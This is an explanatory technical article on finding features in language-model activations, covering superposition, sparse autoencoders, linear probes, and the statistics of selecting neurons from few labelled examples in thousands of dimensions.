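# Feature selection and dimensionality in interpreting the internal representations of large models

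## Activations, concepts and features

Interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work concerns large language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Training sets the billions of numbers in such a model, and no programmer decides what any of them means. Researchers want to work out their meaning afterwards, partly for safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that reverse engineering models would help explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

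Researchers often look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They can collect labelled examples of a concept, such as sentences in French and in other languages, and select the parts of the network whose activations vary with the label. They can also use an algorithm to learn many thousands of directions from the network's activations without labels, then work out what each direction means. Both approaches are difficult because there are thousands of dimensions, an unknown number of features and, often, few labelled examples.

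### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model computes a list of d numbers for every token at each of its layers. That list is an activation, and d is the width of the layer. Some models produce one such list for a whole text. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied two text-embedding models of this kind, which have widths of 3,072 and 4,096. An activation is also a point in a space of d dimensions, so one can speak of directions in that space.

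Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, the token embedding, and then passes it through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each layer applies a linear map to the vector it receives, does further computation on the result, and adds its output to that vector. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

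Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has to carry the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

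The word "activation" can refer to the vector in the residual stream or to the vector of neuron outputs. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons, by contrast, form what researchers call a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. This gives some reason to hope that a single neuron stands for a single thing.

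A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which the neurons examined fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. This number depends partly on judgment, since two related patterns may be counted as one concept or two. Still, polysemanticity makes individual neurons less useful for detecting concepts. Someone using the neuron from *Towards Monosemanticity* to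 detect Korean text, for example, would also pick up academic citations.

### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, combinations of them might be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis makes this precise. Write f(x) for the activation on an input x. Suppose there are M features, and let zᵢ(x) be the strength of feature i on that input, which is zero when the feature is absent. Each feature has its own direction aᵢ, a vector of d numbers. Then the hypothesis is that

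f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

or, with the directions collected as the columns of a matrix A, f(x) = Az(x). On the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", an example from Peng and colleagues, the active features might include tennis, Novak Djokovic, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Almost every other entry of z(x) would be zero. Only the last step, from features to activation, is linear. Working out from a string of tokens that a victory was decisive may take any amount of non-linear computation.

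The number of concepts, M, can exceed the number of dimensions, d. For example, a layer might have two dimensions and three concepts: "is in French", "is about tennis" and "is a question". Each concept has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced 120 degrees apart. French is (1, 0), tennis is (−0.5, 0.87) and questions are (−0.5, −0.87). We measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's arrow (multiplying the matching coordinates and adding), then setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU would.

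| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products (French, tennis, question) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and tennis | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readout is perfect. When two are present, it picks out the right concepts but at half their strength, because each arrow partly cancels the other. When all three are present, the arrows cancel completely, and a French question about tennis looks the same as a text with none of these properties. The scheme works as long as z(x) is sparse, meaning that few concepts occur together.

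Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal (at right angles). Interference is the unwanted contribution of one feature to the readout of another. Two dimensions leave very little room for superposition, but a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so a given neuron helps represent several.

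Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They created artificial data with five features of unequal importance and trained a tiny network to compress them into two dimensions, then reconstruct all five through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The ReLU was essential, since a purely linear network never kept more than the two most important features, however sparse the data. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

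In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that early layers of real language models represent compound words such as "social security" with small combinations of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one concept, such as Python code, though they did not think their methods could prove this.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's next token perfectly but has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the average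 loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of input, even though the example involves no superposition. They also trained networks in which superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

### How far the hypothesis holds

The idea of meaningful directions goes back to word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a single word. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This arithmetic does not work reliably. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

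There are also general reasons to expect linear structure. A network consists mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. But not all features are directions. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong form of the claim that all features are directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, while accepting that directions approximate many features well. The weaker claim that some features are directions is hard to refute, since one good example makes it true.

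Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which concept researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which seemed to be evidence of a non-linear code. Researchers later tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99%, showing that the model represented the board linearly in those terms.

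Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some fixed vector recovers each feature's strength, up to a small error. In the example with three arrows, the first holds but the second fails, because the dot products gave 0.5 where the true strengths were 1. The true strengths are still recoverable, because every point of the plane lies between two neighbouring arrows and only one pair of non-negative strengths for those arrows adds up to it. However, finding the right pair of arrows is a non-linear step. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation for the same number of features.

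### Two meanings of "feature", and two ways to find one

In statistics, a feature is usually a column in a table of data. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, call the raw columns "variables" and the columns computed from them "features", but use the words interchangeably when the distinction doesn't matter. Their leading example is a table with one row per patient and one column per gene. All the features are already in the table, and the task is to find which ones matter.

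Interpretability researchers are looking for features, but they have no list of them and no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers several definitions and finds fault with each. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has learned but biologists have not discovered. It helps to distinguish three terms. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone can name it. A candidate variable is a column available to a selection method, which a statistician would call a feature.

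Feature selection keeps some of the candidate variables and discards the others, while feature extraction constructs new ones. Guyon and Elisseeff show how extraction can help with an example in which two variables each separate two groups, with group averages at −1 and 1 and independent noise of standard deviation 1. Selecting either variable leaves the noise unchanged, but averaging the two divides its standard deviation by √2 and keeps the distance between the group averages the same. However, the new variable is a mixture, so someone has to interpret it.

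Picking out the neurons that best track a label is feature selection. Sparse autoencoders extract features without labels. They are networks that learn a dictionary of directions by reconstructing activations from a few of those directions at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on language models moved from single neurons to such dictionaries in late 2023, and how by 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI were training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One can also extract a dictionary first and then use labels to select features from it.

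### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled concept. In the usual linear form it is a vector b, and the prediction depends on the dot product of b with the activation. High accuracy on new texts shows that the activation carries information about the label, which may not be exactly the concept the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect anything political if all the examples are names of people, or any person if the negative examples are random words.

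A probe's vector can point in a different direction from the feature it detects. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The best probe for "cat" is then (1, −1), which gives 1 on the "cat" direction and 0 on the "happy" direction. Garg and colleagues conclude more generally that a probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but that those directions may be strongly correlated with one another.

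An accurate probe doesn't establish whether the network uses the information. To test this, researchers change an activation, let the rest of the network run, and compare the output. Ablation removes something, for example by setting a neuron to zero or subtracting a feature's contribution. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic increased the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Under superposition, changing one feature can unintentionally alter the readout of another. In the example with three arrows, adding the tennis arrow to a French text at (1, 0) moves the activation to (0.5, 0.87), which lowers the readout for French from 1 to 0.5.

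### Three views of what these methods find

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally made of features, or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They left the question open, but leaned towards the first view because similar features recur in different models. There are now three competing views.

On one view, selecting features with labels is sounder than learning a dictionary, whatever the network's basic units are. The researcher states the concept in advance and can test on held-out examples how well the chosen units track it. If this view is right, a plain probe or a few selected neurons should detect a named concept at least as well as features from a learned dictionary, even when labels are scarce. Dictionaries would be useful mainly when researchers don't know what to label.

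A more ambitious view is that a network has its own definite set of features and that unlabelled dictionaries recover them. Peng and colleagues turn this into a theory with falsifiable predictions. Many of the directions in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should share the features that are common in both. A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and their narrower subdivisions, such as "music" and "jazz". One would also expect interventions on the recovered features to change the output in the way their labels suggest.

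Sceptics hold that the extracted features depend largely on the method. They can point out that sparse autoencoders which differ only in their random starting values learn partly different features, and that a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrow ones in a larger dictionary. If they are right, the set of features should keep changing with the starting values, the size of the dictionary and the number of directions it may use at once, and should not stabilise as the dictionary grows. Dictionaries trained on the activations of a network with random weights should also yield many directions that people find easy to label. This last prediction matters because agreement between runs cannot settle the question alone, since two runs of the same algorithm may agree through shared biases.

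## Why many dimensions and few examples make features hard to find

Researchers can record activations much faster than anyone can label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 25,000 hours to read that much text. Researchers who use labels to select features therefore have to choose among thousands of candidate variables using few labeled examples. Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it has plenty of activations to learn from, but a rare concept occurs in very few of them.

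### Five quantities

Researchers call each hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder a latent, and its direction in the dictionary an atom. In their work on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders with 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. These are realistic sizes for a worked example.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
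|---|---|---|
| Width of the layer | d | 2,304 |
| Features that the network represents | M | unknown |
| Latents in the dictionary | m | 73,728 |
| Labelled examples | n | 100 or 1,000 |
| Unlabelled activations | | 500 million |

The researcher chooses m, the number of atoms in the dictionary, so a dictionary with 73,728 atoms is not evidence that M, the number of features in the network, is also 73,728. The researcher also controls the sparsity level k, which is the number of latents active on one token. Korznikov and colleagues tried five levels between 80 and 320, and the example uses their middle value, 160. The calculations below apply published formulas to these sizes for illustration and are not findings about Gemma.

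### Empty space and nearly orthogonal directions

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the way volume grows exponentially as dimensions are added. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate it with a grid whose points are 0.01 apart. A line of length 1 needs 100 points, but a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs 10 billion. In the Gemma example, splitting each of the 2,304 coordinates in half produces about 10⁶⁹³ boxes, and almost all of them are empty because there are only 500 million activations.

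Distances also become less informative. If 73,728 unit vectors point in random directions, every pair of them is between about 1.3 and 1.5 apart, so the nearest neighbour of a point is barely nearer than the farthest. A method that learns about each small region of the space from nearby examples therefore has little information to use. Researchers have to assume some structure instead, for example that a concept corresponds to one direction or that few features are active at once.

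High dimension also has the advantage of making superposition possible. In d = 2,304 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of 2,304 small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. This dot product is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.02, so the vectors are almost at right angles. Among the 2.7 billion pairs formed by 73,728 random directions, even the largest cosine should stay below about 0.14, which is an angle of 82 degrees.

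The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width, d. If cosines up to 0.2 are acceptable, choosing directions at random gives about e^(0.2²d/4) of them, or 10 billion at a width of about 2,300. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can hold exponentially many features even if each must be recoverable with a dot product, provided that few are active together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives similar upper and lower bounds for features that each take up several dimensions.

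Real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that features which occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Still, a layer of this width has plenty of room for directions, and the difficulty is finding the right ones.

### Probes that fit any labels

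Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 1,000 labelled texts and it classifies all of them correctly. This would be impressive in two dimensions, but in 2,304 dimensions it is guaranteed. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, showed in 1965 how many ways of labelling n points a flat boundary can reproduce. The answer depends only on n and d, as long as the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. A boundary that need not pass through the origin can produce

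2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

For three points in a plane, the formula gives 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no straight line can separate are the ones that give each diagonal pair of corners its own label.

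In general, a linear probe can fit every labelling when n is at most d + 1. In the Gemma example, the limit is 2,305 texts, so a researcher could label 1,000 texts by tossing a coin and find a probe with perfect training accuracy. At twice the limit, 4,610 texts, a probe can still fit exactly half of all labellings.

Separating a single example from the rest is easier still. Vompa describes stochastic separation theorems, a family of results about large sets of random points. With high probability, a flat boundary can separate any one point from all the others, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. A probe for a concept with only one positive example would therefore almost always fit its training data perfectly.

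A probe trained on 1,000 texts may still work on new ones, and it may well find the concept if the concept strongly affects the activation. Checking this requires held-out texts. Even if the probe is accurate on them, its direction remains uncertain, because infinitely many directions fit the training labels equally well and the training procedure picks one of them.

### Chance correlations

A researcher can avoid fitting thousands of weights at once by scoring each latent separately and keeping those that correlate best with the label. But in a small sample, irrelevant latents also correlate with the label by chance, and the more latents the researcher tests, the higher the best chance correlation will be. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) calls this effect "spurious correlation" and warns that it can lead to false scientific discoveries.

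*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) shows that this is the same geometry as packing directions into a layer. Subtracting the average from one latent's values on the n labelled texts and scaling the result to length 1 gives a unit vector. Doing the same with the labels gives another, and the correlation between the latent and the label is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Each vector has n entries, but subtracting the average uses up one dimension. A researcher with 100 labelled texts therefore has only 99 dimensions in which to keep the latents apart from the label, compared with the 2,304 the network has for keeping its directions apart.

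If the label has nothing to do with any of p variables, Zhang proves that for large p the highest correlation is unlikely to exceed

√(1 − p^(−2/(n−2))).

When n is much larger than ln p, this is close to the simpler √(2 ln p / n), which for 73,728 latents gives 0.47 at n = 100 and 0.15 at n = 1,000. The table uses the full formula. The table's second column gives the typical correlation of a single irrelevant variable, which follows from the distribution of chance correlations in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017).

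| Labelled texts | One irrelevant variable | Best of 2,304 | Best of 73,728 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Suppose one latent tracks the concept with a correlation of 0.3. Among 73,728 latents and 100 texts, several irrelevant latents would probably score higher. With 1,000 texts, the relevant latent would stand out clearly. Adding texts helps far more than removing variables, because the highest score expected by chance depends on the number of variables only through its logarithm. Corrections for multiple testing use the same relationship to raise the required score as the number of variables grows.

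Choosing several variables together makes chance fits better. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) used gene-expression data from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method chose 25 of these, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. They call this "a remarkable fit" but point out that it has to be compared with how well the best 25 of 47,292 irrelevant variables would do. With 1,000 texts, their approximation for independent variables gives a correlation of about 0.3 for the best combination of five irrelevant latents out of 73,728, twice that of the best single latent.

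These formulas can be badly wrong for latents that are rarely active. Zhang's results require either the label or the variables to be normally distributed, but a yes-or-no label is not, and neither are latents that are usually zero. For example, suppose only one of 100 texts is about glaciers, and 1,000 irrelevant latents are each active on exactly one text. By chance, about ten of these latents will be active only on the glacier text, so they will have a correlation of 1 with the label. The formula for 1,000 variables gives an upper limit of only 0.36.

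The ceiling can also be far too high to be informative. If 50 of the 100 texts are positive, a latent active on only one text cannot have a correlation above about 0.1, however relevant it is. Fan and colleagues relax the normality assumption, but their approximation gets worse when variables take extreme values. A latent active on one token in 10,000 is about 100 standard deviations above its average whenever it is active.

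### The minimum number of labels

A different argument gives a limit that no method can beat, whatever scoring it uses. It comes from group testing, which began in the 1940s when the United States army was screening recruits for syphilis. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many soldiers and testing the mixture (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019, *Group Testing*). A negative result would clear the whole group. The mathematical problem is to find a few infected people among many with as few tests as possible.

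T yes-or-no tests have 2^T possible sets of results. If there are more possible groups of infected people than sets of results, two groups must produce the same results, and nobody can tell them apart. The number of tests must therefore be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible groups.

Suppose that a concept depends on exactly five of 73,728 latents, and that any five are equally plausible beforehand. There are about 1.8 × 10²², or 2⁷⁴, ways to choose them. Each binary label supplies at most one bit of information, so a researcher needs at least 74 labels to identify the five. Identifying a single relevant latent would take at least 17.

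A label supplies a full bit only if both answers are equally likely, as *The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015) explains for tests. If a researcher labels random texts and 1% of them contain the concept, most labels are "no", and each label supplies about 0.08 bits on average. The minimum number of labels then rises from 74 to about 900. If only one text in a thousand contains the concept, the minimum is about 6,500. Researchers can avoid this by building a balanced set, for instance by using keywords to search for positive examples. But those examples may share properties that the search introduced, and the selected latents may track the keyword and miss the wider concept.

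Real tasks can be easier or harder than this calculation suggests. If several latents carry almost the same information, it may not matter which one the researcher selects. Mistaken labels increase the number of examples required, and practical methods may need far more than the lower limit of 74. Even so, that limit is much smaller than the 2,305 examples that a linear probe on the raw activation can fit whatever their labels. The difference comes from assuming that only five latents matter.

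### Why sparsity helps

Sparsity also helps researchers work out which features produced an activation. Suppose they already know every feature's direction. The activation gives them 2,304 equations for 73,728 unknown feature strengths, so infinitely many solutions fit. But if only 160 of the strengths are non-zero, there may be only one solution that is sparse enough.

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies this problem. One of its founding papers, *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004), showed how to reconstruct a sparse signal very accurately from a small number of random measurements. The required number of dimensions is a constant times k ln(m/k), where k is the number of active features. For k = 160, k ln(m/k) is about 980, before multiplying by the constant.

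This only works if the directions are well behaved. Near-orthogonality of each pair is not enough, because a group of directions can cancel even when no two of them do. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, therefore introduced a condition on groups, which researchers call the restricted isometry property. In words, a combination of a few directions must have nearly the same length that it would have if the directions were exactly at right angles. In symbols, let A be the matrix whose columns are the directions, and let z be a list of strengths. For each s, let δₛ be the smallest number such that

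(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. A small δₛ means that every group of s directions is close to orthogonal.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two sets of k active features can produce the same activation. Suppose z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries and Az = Az′. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and A maps it to zero. The left-hand inequality then implies that the difference is zero, so z and z′ are identical.

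The three arrows for French, tennis and questions show how the condition can fail. Any two satisfy it, with δ₂ = 0.5, so the solution is always unique when only one concept is active. But all three add up to zero, so δ₃ = 1. If strengths may be negative, French at strength 1 produces the same activation as tennis and questions at strength −1 each.

Even though the solution is unique, finding it by checking every possible set of 160 features would take far too long. Candes and Tao prove that a faster method works under a somewhat stricter condition, for example when δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is below ¼. Among all the lists of strengths that reproduce the activation, this method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which standard software can find efficiently.

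Whether 2,304 dimensions are enough depends on the constant. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) estimates that recovering one given sparse signal from random measurements takes 2k ln(m/k) + 2k dimensions. Rudelson's *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* gives a guarantee for all sparse signals at once, which is harder and needs up to 11.7k(1.5 + ln(m/k)) dimensions.

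| Active features k | k ln(m/k) | Dimensions for one given signal | Dimensions for all signals at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 550 | 1,250 | 7,800 |
| 160 | 980 | 2,280 | 14,300 |
| 320 | 1,740 | 4,120 | 26,000 |

The more optimistic estimate is that Gemma's 2,304 dimensions can barely fit 160 active features and cannot fit 320. Rudelson's guarantee does not cover even 80. Both formulas assume random directions, and a trained network may arrange its features better or worse than random.

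Nobody can check the restricted isometry property directly for a dictionary of this size, because a full check would have to cover about 10⁴⁹⁴ ways to choose 160 of the 73,728 atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) propose an approximate version that covers only the combinations of atoms that occur in real activations. Researchers can measure this version, but it provides no assurance about unusual combinations.

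Most sparse autoencoders also estimate feature strengths much more simply than compressed sensing does, by applying one linear map and then removing small values. With random directions and 160 features of strength 1, interference causes a typical error of √(160/2,304), or about 0.26, in the estimate for an inactive feature. Among more than 73,000 inactive features, the largest error would be about 1.2, so some inactive features would look stronger than active ones.

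Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout that works for every sparse combination needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k², which is 25,600 in this example. Vompa shows that the requirement falls to about k ln m if the readout only has to succeed with high probability for a given set of active features. Even then, the formula guarantees errors below 0.5 with 99% probability for only about 17 features in 2,304 dimensions.

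Features in language models vary widely in strength, however, so the strongest ones are easier to read than this suggests. Methods that work in several steps can do better still by subtracting the features they have already found and searching what remains.

All of this assumed that the researcher knows the feature directions. In practice, the researcher has to learn them from the activations too. Uniqueness theorems for dictionaries show that this is possible in principle with enough varied data, but the data may contain too few varied examples of rare features.

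### Rare concepts

When 160 of 73,728 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on one token in 461, or more than a million times in 500 million tokens. But concepts vary enormously in frequency, and one that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears only about 50 times in the same data. Labelling doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to find those 50 tokens first.

Fifty examples may be too few to locate a direction in 2,304 dimensions, even if a researcher knows exactly which tokens they are. Suppose the researcher averages the activations on those tokens and subtracts the overall average. The rare feature contributes a vector of length 1 to each activation. If 159 other features of the same strength are also active, in random directions, they add a background vector of length about 12.6. Averaging over 50 tokens shrinks the background to about 1.8, which is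 still longer than the rare feature's vector. The resulting estimate has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true direction. Reaching a cosine of 0.8 would take about 280 occurrences, or 2.8 billion tokens of text. A method that first removed the common features could work with fewer occurrences.

Another reason dictionary learning can miss rare features is that it minimises the average reconstruction error, which a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens hardly affects. Peng and colleagues prove that a good dictionary of size m will recover a feature if its frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the m most common. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, this guarantees recovery of the √m most common features, up to a constant factor. For 73,728 latents, √m is about 270. Their simulations recovered a much larger fraction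 of features than the guarantee covers, so the guarantee is probably too pessimistic.

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test how a feature's frequency affects whether sparse autoencoders recover it. They generated 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder with exactly as many latents as features. When the most common features appeared in one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, three kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

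When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the long tail of rare features had clearly limited its performance. The other three kinds still recovered almost nothing, so rarity cannot explain all their failures. The data also had unusually few dimensions, only 100, while the estimate for a single given signal with 20 active features out of 3,200 is about 240.

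## Choosing among existing units with labelled examples

A researcher who wants to know how a network represents a particular concept can search a layer's existing neurons without first learning a dictionary. The neurons' activations on a set of labelled texts form a table with one row per text and one column per neuron. Long-established statistical methods for choosing columns in such tables can find the neuron, or the small group of neurons, that best predicts the label. These methods also apply to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

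With labelled examples, the researcher fixes the concept in advance and does not have to work out afterwards what a direction means. Testing on held-out texts can show that the result is wrong. The simplest methods take less than a second. Labels also help with rare concepts, since a researcher can collect more examples of them.

Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe restricted to a few neurons has little capacity to learn the concept itself. A probe on one neuron has only a weight and a threshold to fit, far fewer parameters than a probe on the whole activation. High accuracy is therefore better evidence that the network represents the concept, although the best of thousands of neurons may still score well by chance. Researchers can also reuse a labelled dataset on other models.

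### Filters

Selection methods differ in how they use the classifier that will make the final prediction. A filter scores the variables beforehand, without using the classifier. A wrapper trains the classifier on many subsets of variables and keeps the subset that predicts best. An embedded method selects variables while training the classifier once or a few times. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) compares filters with wrappers, and Guyon and Elisseeff describe all three methods.

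The simplest filter for neurons is the mean difference. For neuron j, it is

sⱼ = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it).

The researcher computes this score for every neuron and keeps the neurons with the largest differences. A neuron can score high just because its activations are generally large. Correlation avoids this by dividing by the spread of the activations. The F-statistic also avoids it, by comparing the variance between the two classes with the variance within them.

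These scores can miss some relationships. If a neuron takes middling values on French text and extreme values, both high and low, on everything else, its correlation with the label may be zero. Mutual information would detect the relationship. For a neuron that is either on or off, it is

I(x; y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of neuron state x and label y. It is zero when the neuron and the label are independent. When they always agree and half the texts are positive, it is 1 bit. Real activations vary continuously, so the researcher has to estimate their probability distribution, which is much harder than counting.

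Guyon and Elisseeff suggest that the number of examples a filter needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant variables, while for wrappers it may grow as a power of that number. If so, filters suit a layer with thousands of neurons when there are only a few hundred labelled examples. Their weakness is that they score each neuron separately.

### Pairs that a filter misjudges

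Suppose neurons A and B are each on for half of the texts, independently of each other, and a text has the concept when exactly one of them is on (exclusive-or).

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | absent |
| off | on | present |
| on | off | present |
| on | on | absent |

Whether A is on or off, the concept is present half the time, so A has zero mean difference, zero correlation and zero mutual information with the label. The same is true of B. A filter would discard both neurons, even though together they determine the label exactly.

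As Guyon and Elisseeff point out, a linear classifier cannot separate these classes either, so a linear probe would fail even if the researcher gave it the right two neurons. In other cases, though, a neuron that is useless alone can help a linear probe. Suppose neuron 1 is polysemantic, with an activation of 1 if a text contains either Korean or academic citations, 2 if it contains both, and 0 if it contains neither. Neuron 2 has an activation of 1 if the text contains citations and 0 otherwise. If each concept is present in half the texts, independently of the other, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.71 with Korean and neuron 2 has a correlation of zero. But subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's gives a perfect detector of Korean.

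Filters also tend to pick duplicates. Suppose neuron A averages 1 on French texts and −1 on others, with noise of standard deviation 1. Neuron B is a copy of A with a little extra noise. Neuron C is a weaker detector that averages 0.8 and −0.8, but its noise is independent of A's.

| Neuron | Correlation with the label | Correlation with A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | | |
| B | 0.71 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
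| C | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

A filter that selects two neurons keeps A and B. A probe on A alone classifies 84% of texts correctly, and adding B doesn't change this. Adding C instead would raise accuracy to 90%.

One remedy is minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, or mRMR, which Hanchuan Peng, Fuhui Long and Chris Ding set out in 2005. It starts with the most relevant variable and then repeatedly adds the variable x with the highest value of

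I(x; y) − (average of I(x; s) over the variables s already selected).

The first term rewards relevance to the label, and the second penalises overlap with units already chosen. MathWorks' *minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance feature selection*, a page offering code for the method, notes that correlation can replace mutual information. The last column of the table uses correlation, and on those scores mRMR would choose C after A.

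However, mRMR makes the other problem worse. In the Korean example, neuron 2 has zero relevance and a correlation of 0.71 with neuron 1, so its score is −0.71. mRMR would therefore reject the one neuron that completes the detector. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that even very strongly correlated variables can complement each other.

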